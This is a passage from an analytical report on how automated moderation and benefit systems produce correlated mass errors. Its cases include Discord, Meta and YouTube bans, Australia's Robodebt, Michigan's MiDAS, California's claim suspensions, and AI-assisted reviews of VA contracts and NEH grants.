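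Most of the headlines featured grids, but by Vishnevskiy's count grids caused few of the bans. The weekend does not seem to have been unusually bad, either. If the bug had been active since 1 May, the earliest possible date, 8,000 bans by early July would average about 125 a day, and the weekend's 200 bans over two days average 100. The weekend probably attracted attention because its victims had something obvious in common. Someone banned over a chessboard can recognise their own case in a stranger's Minecraft screenshot, whereas people banned over assorted other pictures have no sign that their cases are related.

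Discord has not explained why its software matched grids to harmful material. A method like the one described above could plausibly struggle with regular patterns, because they can shrink to nearly uniform grey, and tiny differences in brightness then determine all the digits. Discord also has not said whether a learned model was involved. Dellinger notes that the company seemed to avoid the term "AI", although it had previously written about using machine learning to detect child sexual abuse material.

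Discord said that it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that users disputed this in a note added to the company's post. The same article calls 8,000 very small compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, and it is about 0.004% of them. That percentage is a poor measure of the matching's accuracy because most users probably never had an image flagged. A better measure would compare the errors with the number of correct matches over the same two months, which Discord has not given.

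### Meta's suspensions in 2025

In June 2025, administrators of Facebook Groups began receiving automated messages saying that Meta had suspended their groups for breaking its rules. BBC News' *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* describes a group of more than 680,000 members who shared memes about insects. Meta told the founder that the group had broken the policy on dangerous organisations or individuals. The administrator of a group about AI, with 3.5 million members, said Meta had suspended both the group and his own account for a few hours, then told him its technology had made a mistake.

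Meta acknowledged that a "technical error" had affected some groups, and later told Social Media Today that it had resolved the problem. Facebook told many administrators to expect their groups back within 48 hours. The company did not say how many groups it had suspended or what the error was. It is not known whether a learned model misjudged the groups or whether, as at Discord, the fault was in the step that carried out the action. Even the number of groups would understate the damage, because one wrong suspension can cut off millions of members.

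Users alleged a much larger problem. In BBC News' *'There is a problem'*, the woman who started a petition against the bans said they also affected personal accounts, business accounts and pages. The petition had almost 22,000 signatures when the BBC first reported on the groups, and over 36,000 by August. Many of those affected said Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and that AI imposed the bans and rejected the appeals. Meta denied that there was a wider problem and said it was not aware of a spike in mistaken suspensions.

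BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* follows several of the more than 500 people who contacted the BBC about bans. A shop owner in Eindhoven lost an account with more than 5,000 followers in April, and Meta restored it the week the BBC asked about it. A 21-year-old woman in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. She wondered whether the software had misread a photograph of her and a friend in bikini tops, but Meta never told her which post had led to the ban. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules.

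Human review did not always help. Instagram banned a former teacher in London in May for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong, but it banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta about his case.

The restored accounts are good evidence that those bans were mistakes, but not that the mistakes had a common cause. In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments or images relating to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly removed 6,350 accounts without any bug or change in the error rate. Hundreds of users could therefore have had valid complaints to bring to the BBC, and Meta could still be right that there was no spike.

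A real spike could look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, someone would need to know when the wrongful bans occurred and which rule, model version or stored image triggered each one. The users could not supply this information because Meta had not told them which posts led to their bans.

### YouTube's linked channels

YouTube's rules bar the owner of a terminated channel from using, owning or creating any other. The ban also covers channels on which that person appears repeatedly or prominently. If YouTube wrongly links a creator's channel to a terminated one, it treats a stranger's violations as the creator's own. Enderman, a creator with about 350,000 subscribers, said this had happened in November 2025.

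A bad decision can also spread between accounts that have been linked correctly. Search Engine Journal describes a creator who lost a channel with more than 100,000 subscribers over a comment written on a different account at age 13. Both accounts apparently belonged to the same person, but YouTube later apologised and said that the ban "was a mistake on our end".

After creators complained in public, YouTube spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned, outside its usual process. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025) reports that on 13 November the company said it had found no bugs, had upheld the vast majority of the channel terminations and had reversed only a handful. Many of the channels it refused to restore had uploaded spam, such as automatically generated videos or material copied from other creators.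 The company also said it uses both automation and people to find and terminate related channels.

This is some evidence against a general malfunction. If a faulty rule had caused most of the disputed terminations, YouTube should have reversed more than a handful of them. But YouTube was reviewing its own decisions, and it published neither the exact numbers nor a separate result for channels it had terminated because of a link. A fault that affected only those channels could produce a handful of reversals among hundreds of spam cases.

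Even a low error rate could affect many people. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* says that YouTube terminated that many channels in 2025 and did not disclose how many terminations it had reversed on appeal. If one in 1,000 was a mistake, 12,000 channels were wrongly terminated. Most of their owners would have had too few followers for a public complaint to spread.

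The ordinary appeals process gives creators one attempt, within a year of the termination. YouTube says a person reviews each appeal against a content decision. But in early November, several creators reported rejections within minutes and doubted that anyone had looked at their case. A rejection that fast would leave little time to investigate whether two channels had the same owner, though it does not prove that software made the decision, since a reviewer can recognise obvious spam almost immediately.

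YouTube has continued to expand its use of AI. In December 2025 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told *Time* that AI moderation was improving "literally every week", according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* (2025). Frequent updates may well make the average decision more accurate, but any update can also introduce a new fault that affects many channels at once, so the November review is weak evidence about later versions of the system.

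### What is known about bans, appeals and linked accounts at Meta

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how Meta bans people. It was published in June and was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban. The Board found that Meta had been right to ban an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But the Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who did not understand why they had lost their own accounts or thought the reason was wrong, and it used the case to examine Meta's system for banning accounts as a whole.

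Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways. Under the strikes system, violations add up over a year, and Meta bans an account that reaches a threshold. Under what the Board calls the "one and done" approach, Meta bans an account for a single violation if it is serious enough, such as child sexual exploitation or a credible threat of violence.

A wrong strike usually has little effect on the user at first, and the user or Meta may discover the mistake before enough strikes accumulate for a ban. That protection is weaker when one mistake causes several strikes, as might happen to someone who has posted many copies of a wrongly banked image. Under the "one and done" approach, a single false match can end the account immediately, and if the match is for child exploitation, the user also faces a grave accusation. Many of the commenters said this had happened to them.

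Instagram also has few intermediate penalties. Facebook can suspend accounts for increasingly long periods, but Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a fixed period to make penalties fairer. A mistaken read-only period would also do less harm than a mistaken ban.

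Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user. Two of these had also posted about the journalist, which suggests that Meta disabled the rest because of who owned them. The decision does not explain how Meta established the links, and none of the Board's proposed industry principles covers penalties across linked accounts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that in Europe the automated bans also extend to WhatsApp, which many people there rely on for work and childcare.

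Platforms can also ban people for what someone else did with their accounts. Some commenters told the Board that strangers had broken into and used their accounts before Meta banned them. The Next Web describes a woman who had run a community group for 17 years and lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. In such cases the software may judge the material correctly, but the wrong person loses the account.

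Commenters also complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal, but said an automated appeal may be worthless, since there is no reason to expect a different answer if it runs the same information through the same process. In the terms of the previous section, the errors of the first decision and the appeal then have a correlation close to 1. The Board recommended giving priority to human review in borderline cases and letting users explain their case in writing, which would at least give the second decision new information.

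Users have often had the best chance of reaching a person at a platform if they knew an employee or attracted a journalist's attention. The journalist who received threats from the banned account got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew. Some banned users recovered their accounts after the BBC or the *New York Times* contacted the company. These routes favour people with connections. They also make complaints less useful for detecting wider errors, because Meta can restore the few accounts that reporters ask about without finding the others affected by the same mistake.

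In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the *New York Times* that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had imposed all five bans the newspaper asked about.

If these figures are right, the average decision has improved. For every 100 people staff wrongly banned, the new tools would wrongly ban about 87. But these averages do not show whether the tools' mistakes are more closely correlated than the staff's, or whether the AI that handles appeals tends to repeat the errors of the AI that imposed the ban. In March, a couple with nearly a million followers lost the accounts for their English-teaching business. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they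 could not request another review. Under such a rule, if the first appeal repeats a mistake, the mistake is final unless someone outside the process intervenes.

### What outsiders cannot establish

The most basic missing figure is the share of banned accounts that had broken no rule. Meta's estimated precision of 91% on Facebook, mentioned earlier, is an average over the whole platform, and deleting one comment is much less serious than banning someone for child exploitation. Researchers cannot estimate the share because a ban usually hides the account and its posts, and the user may not know which post caused it.

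The overturn rate is a poor substitute. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of the owners appeal and 40 of them win. The overturn rate is 80%. The number of mistaken bans is at least 40, if the successful appeals were decided correctly, but it could be close to 1,000. The 950 owners who didn't appeal may have deserved their bans, or they may have given up or never learned that they could appeal. A low overturn rate may mean that the bans were correct, or that the people deciding the appeals repeated the original mistakes. The former teacher's ban counted as upheld after a human moderator reviewed it, and Instagram said only later that he had done nothing wrong.

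Outsiders also cannot tell how many mistakes had a common cause. To count them, a platform would have to group its reversed decisions by the stored image, rule, model version or account link that produced them. Meta clearly had such data for the cartoon, since it could tell the Board how many appeals resulted from that one entry. The public learned the number only because one user's appeal reached the Board and the Board chose to hear it. Discord's count became public because the company chose to release it after a weekend of complaints. Similar incidents may have occurred without a complaint that attracted attention, and the known cases do not show how many.

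In its decision on account bans, the Board asks platforms to publish more data, including the number of accounts disabled under each rule, the number disabled after government requests, and breakdowns by region and language. These figures could show a sudden rise in bans under one rule. However, the list does not include the number of bans that were mistaken or that the platform later reversed. Even with all of these figures, outsiders would be unable to tell whether a sudden rise came from a faulty match or a real wave of abuse.

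## How did single rules produce mass errors in benefit systems?

Benefit agencies' mistakes are better documented than platforms' because courts, auditors and public inquiries can force agencies to disclose them. In three of the best documented cases, from Australia, Michigan and California, an agency used one automated test to demand or withhold money from a very large number of people. The Australian and Michigan systems used fixed rules rather than a learned model, and it is unclear whether California's fraud screen used a learned model. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how often models err. They are better evidence about how an agency turns a suspicion into a debt or a stopped payment, because that step would work in much the same way if a model had raised the suspicion.

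### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It ran pilots in 2015 and launched the full online version in September 2016. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the report's overview.

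Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and claimants report this themselves. The department also received tax records of what each employer had paid, but these often gave only a total for the year. It used software to compare the two and asked claimants to explain any discrepancy online. If a claimant did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and the department demanded repayment of the difference.

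Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or $26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The claimant truthfully reports no income while on benefits and is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight. The software averages the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the claimant appears to have earned $1,000 in each. That income would reduce each payment by $450, so the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to $6,435, almost all of the $6,500 the claimant received, although the claimant owes nothing.

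The average is also $1,000 too low for the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the calculated debt because the claimant received no benefits then. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the wages over only those six months and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. People with uneven earnings are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the department applied the assumption to a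 group for which it was often wrong.

Before Robodebt, staff checked discrepancies by hand. Each year they picked the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required detailed pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. It left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, it moved to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its earlier trials. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

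The error rate depends on what counts as an error. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Every debt based only on averaging was therefore unlawful, which corresponds to an intra-batch correlation of 1. But some of the people billed for these debts did owe money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a separate category for people whose debts, when recalculated from better evidence, were at least as large as the amount the government had collected. The share of people who owed nothing is unknown.

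### Why Robodebt took so long to stop

In late 2014, before the first pilot, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. By December 2016, three months after the full launch, newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts. Despite the legal warning and these reports, the government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019.

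One reason is that officials misled people who could have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. In April that year, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules matched the law, and ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

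Appeals also failed to expose the rule. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averages did not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, much as Meta restored individual copies of the Colombian cartoon but left the image in its bank. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. When one claimant went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging.

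The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. A first class action settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022. Lawyers reopened it because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they settled. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, which adds $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Claimants who ask for an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until mid-2028, almost 12 years after the full launch.

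The refunds and settlements total about $1.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of tests.

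MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly. midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, says that the system used "income-spreading" rules that produced many false positives. For example, if a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, an even spread would show $600 a week throughout, including seven weeks on benefits, which is the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

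When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the facts behind the discrepancy. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the software found them guilty of fraud by default. Some answers also led to a fraud finding. According to vLex's text of the ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, one question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. A fraud finding ended the person's benefits and added a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone who had received $2,000 too much would owe $10,000. The agency could take this money from wages and tax refunds.

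The software assumed both that wages were spread evenly and that anyone who did not answer had lied. Many people may never have seen the questions. The system looked back six years, and its messages often went to online accounts at least six months after people had returned to work, according to the Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, was campaigning against the system, but the district court also found that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people that it was accusing them of fraud.

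The state later reviewed all 62,784 fraud penalties from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made entirely by software and findings that an investigator had also handled:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
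| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. It reversed 85% of the findings made by the software alone and 44% of those that involved investigators. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the investigators helped. The reversal rate was still high in their cases, perhaps because they relied on the same records as the software.

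Other reports give higher error rates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives 93% for findings without human review, but that figure dates from before the state had finished its review. The 92% in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) covers only findings that people appealed. The 85% is a better estimate of the software's error rate because the state checked every unappealed case, although it was checking its own decisions.

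In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than fraud. If the agency had used it only to ask for repayment, many of these people would have owed a fifth as much.

Judges noticed the problem within a year. Government Technology reports that in spring and early summer 2014, claimants were disproving the accusations with records that MiDAS should already have contained. In July, one judge said a false accusation had occurred because the system could not read such information. But the agency kept making automatic findings until August 2015, 22 months after it began making them. As in the earlier queueing example, the burst of errors delayed the remedy for everyone in line. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows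 unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

After its review, the state began refunding $20.8 million. It also agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman*, a class action that claimants brought in 2015, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, far fewer than the 40,000 or more the agency first estimated were affected. The state's Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024). The state also decided to spend $78 million on replacing MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports, though it might have needed a new system anyway.

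### California's suspended claims

California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, lost billions of dollars to fraud in 2020. That December it hired a contractor to screen existing claims for signs of fraud. Around New Year's Eve, the department suspended 1.4 million claims without warning and told 1.1 million of the people affected to verify their identity. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, found that 600,000 of those 1.1 million claims were legitimate. These claimants waited several weeks to get their payments back.

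At least 55% of the flagged claims were therefore false positives, but the share of honest claims that were flagged was much smaller. The contractor had screened nearly 10 million claims, and if every claim it did not flag was honest, it flagged about 6% of the honest ones. When honest people greatly outnumber fraudsters, even a small error rate produces a list made up mostly of honest people. The department mistakenly assumed that a flag was strong enough evidence to stop a payment before asking any questions.

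The true share of false positives was probably above 55%, because many of the remaining 500,000 people had not failed any check. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the department's figures for mid-February 2021. By then, about 409,000 people had verified their identity, about 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and another 71,000 had given up or been unable to finish. The department classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud.

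Staff could not have resolved the cases quickly by hand. Earlier in the pandemic, fewer than 1% of callers to the department's call centres had reached a staff member, and each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. During this period the department also disqualified 3.4 million claims, nearly always because people had not sent identity documents in time or because staff had not processed the documents. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78% of the decisions they appealed.

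Claimants noticed the suspensions as soon as their payments stopped, and by early 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office was publicly questioning the decision, as ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reported. But the department still required people to unfreeze their accounts one by one. There is no published figure for the total cost, but at the average state benefit of $330 a week, the suspensions would have withheld almost $200 million a week from the 600,000 legitimate claimants if all of them were still due payments. A year later the same department froze 345,000 disability claims over suspected fraud, according to LAist.

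### How silence came to count as guilt

All three agencies made claimants responsible for proving that the automated test was wrong. This was easiest in California, where most people only had to prove who they were. In Michigan, claimants had to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence for it. Australians had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business.

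| | Australia | Michigan | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software took as suspicious | Reported income differed from tax records | Reported income differed from employers' records | The claim had signs of fraud |
| What the claimant had to provide | Details of past pay | Answers within 10 or 14 days | Proof of identity |
| What happened after silence | A debt, with a 10% penalty | A fraud finding, with a fourfold penalty | Payments stayed frozen |

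Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are much more likely to be silent than innocent ones. In these cases, innocent people had many reasons not to reply. They might have moved house, not understood the letter or returned to work long ago. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact with the department.

Treating people who don't reply as guilty can make a poor test look accurate. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fraudsters. None of the fraudsters reply to its letters, and neither do 60% of the 900 honest people. The agency records all 640 people who didn't reply as fraudsters and concludes that its test was right 64% of the time. In fact the test was right 10% of the time, and only 16% of the people who didn't reply were fraudsters. If the letters had been so confusing that 90% of the honest people failed to reply, the agency would have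 recorded 910 fraudsters and concluded that its test was right 91% of the time.

A single rule distorted California's estimate of unemployment fraud. The state's unemployment department estimated that it had lost $1.3 billion to fraud in the regular programme, but it counted claims as fraudulent if people did not confirm their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that many of these people had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. An alternative estimate put the loss as low as $100 million.

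Few people appealed. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, or about 7%, and the state's review found that 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong. In California, about 6% of the 3.4 million disqualifications were appealed. An agency that took the absence of an appeal as agreement would have concluded that at least 93% of its decisions were acceptable.

### The administrators' side

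The agencies had reasons to act in bulk. California faced large-scale organised fraud. According to a California State Assembly summary of the state auditor's findings, the department paid about $10.4 billion between March and December 2020 on claims that it later decided might be fraudulent. This included an estimated $810 million on claims in prisoners' names. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that the vast majority of pandemic fraud was in temporary federal programmes that lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular one. Elaine Howle, a former state auditor, told CalMatters (2023) that the department swung "like a pendulum" between letting fraud in and freezing accounts.

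Since the false accusations, Michigan's unemployment agency has also paid ineligible claims, totaling more than $245 million between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The argument for checking payments was weakest in Australia, where the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary of its report by DFAT, the foreign affairs department. But irregular earnings are hard to report correctly, so claimants could also be overpaid through honest mistakes.

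At 20,000 files a year, Australian staff would have needed 43 years to review all 866,857 discrepancies by hand. However, the Royal Commission thought the staff's earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, because they had started with the largest discrepancies. Automation also saved less work than the department expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions.

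Human decisions were not reliable either. California judges overturned about half of the department's decisions that workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in other states. Staff had denied one claim because they expected employment in the person's occupation to fall by 0.9%, a reason the law does not allow. In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed in the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings. These figures overstate the error rate for all decisions, since people are more likely to appeal wrong ones. But the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that improper denials in California leave between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits unpaid every year. That is comparable to what the 600,000 legitimate claimants would have gone without in three to five weeks of suspension, and many people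 who are improperly denied never receive the money.

Returning to individual decisions would therefore not have prevented large losses to claimants. The agencies could have kept automated screening and changed what happened after a claim was flagged. For California, the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested giving people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their payments. At $330 a week, the state would have paid up to $165 million a week on the 500,000 claims that nobody verified, but legitimate claimants would have been spared a loss of almost $200 million a week. The two amounts are not equivalent, because the department can pay an honest person late but can rarely recover money from a criminal. Still, a late payment can mean missed rent. Suspending payments immediately might have been defensible if most of the unverified claims were fraudulent, but it did far more harm than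 good if most came from people who had missed an email. The department could not tell which was true from the lack of a response.

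## What happens when a language model or an AI agent works through a whole list?

The benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan needed exact rules before a computer could apply them. With a language model, an official can describe a category in a sentence or two and let the model decide which items belong in it. This makes a bulk action much easier to start, but the official may not notice how the model has interpreted the description. If the model misreads it, it will probably repeat the mistake on every similar item in the list.

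AI agents can also act on their conclusions by running commands, and a command can affect far more than the agent intended. An agent may correctly decide that a test folder should be deleted, but its command may also delete live files that the folder links to. Rewording the agent's instructions can correct a misreading, but it does not change what a command can affect.

### The review of veterans' contracts

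In February 2025 President Trump gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, counted 76,000 contracts. To sort them, officials turned to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. He had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that obtained the code for his sorting tool, reported that he started work on 17 March and finished the first version the next day, with an AI model writing some of the code.

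The tool passed each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Broadly, he told the model to spare direct patient care and to flag support services, anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. Experts who reviewed the prompt for ProPublica found that it left key terms undefined, including DEI and "core medical/benefits". The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without being given any prices to compare.

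The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for. The opening pages of a contract usually give only a sparse summary. The model also had no information about how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

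Nearly all of the model's justifications included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". Read literally, the phrase excludes most of what keeps a hospital running. The opening of the prompt, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, included an instruction to spare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care. The model still flagged internet connections for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

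Another contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every field as "not found" and then flagged the contract anyway, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The benefit agencies had treated a claimant's silence in much the same way. Lavingia could have had the tool set aside any contract whose details it failed to extract, since a failed extraction is not evidence of whether the VA needs the service.

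The tool also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These estimates total about $37 billion. The model is unlikely to have reached the same number through 1,100 unrelated misreadings, so most of these errors probably had a common cause. ProPublica found that the tool sometimes read an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were already in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

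The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Nobody outside the VA can tell how many cancellations resulted from the tool. ProPublica reports that the agency said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, while Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655. Lawmakers complained that the VA's lists were incomplete and inaccurate, and two senators asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. The share of flags that were wrong is also unknown, because the published examples are striking mistakes, not a random sample.

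Lavingia said he gave the list to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by its staff, including contracting experts. But employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a service, and one internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to his list, the reviewers would have had little more information than the model did.

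### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, DOGE staff terminated more than 1,400 of its grants. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and the court made the government hand over the spreadsheets and emails behind the decision, so the case is much better documented than the VA review.

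NEH staff had already rated the grants made since January 2021 for any connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". They marked 1,162 grants as "N/A", meaning that none of these labels applied. Justin Fox of DOGE then ran the descriptions of those grants through ChatGPT, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He asked whether each description related at all to DEI, and requested a yes or no followed by an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. The council has published the prompt in full. Fox did not define DEI, and later said he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

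ChatGPT saw only the short description in a spreadsheet, not the application or the expert reviewers' assessments. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives examples. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they would shed light on Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and ended in the tag "#DEI", but mentioned nothing to do with diversity. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that ChatGPT flagged a grant for a museum's heating and air-conditioning system.

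The number of yes answers has to be estimated because the 1,057 grants listed as DEI in Fox's combined spreadsheet include those that NEH staff had flagged themselves. About 400 grants had no flag from staff or ChatGPT. If all of these were among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered yes for about 760, or roughly two in three.

It is less clear how many of the 760 were misreadings of what Fox wanted. He testified that he regarded any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion as DEI, and he defended several of ChatGPT's answers. One of these classified a project about violence against women during the Holocaust as DEI, which the judge called "deeply troubling", according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). By Fox's definition, that answer was correct and the ones about plastics and air conditioning were mistakes, while by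 the NEH staff's ratings all 760 were mistakes. Because nobody wrote down a definition beforehand, there was no agreed standard for measuring ChatGPT's error rate.

ChatGPT's answers also had a limited effect on the outcome, because Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh presumed that grants without a DEI flag were wasteful and terminated most of those too. They put about 1,477 grants on their lists for cancellation and spared only about 40. But they let NEH leaders nominate only unflagged grants to save, so a grant lost that chance if ChatGPT answered yes. If all 40 survivors came from the 400 unflagged grants, an unflagged grant had about a one in ten chance of survival. At that rate, about 76 more grants would have been saved if ChatGPT had answered no for all 760. The number might have been lower, because most of the survivors were archives of famous people, such as the papers of George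 Washington.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, was the person best placed to catch the mistakes. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and when lawyers later showed him examples, he said that several made no sense. He had spotted a weakness from the spreadsheet alone, but he had no power to act on it. In the Discord case, reviewers also reached the right decision, but a bug stopped it from taking effect.

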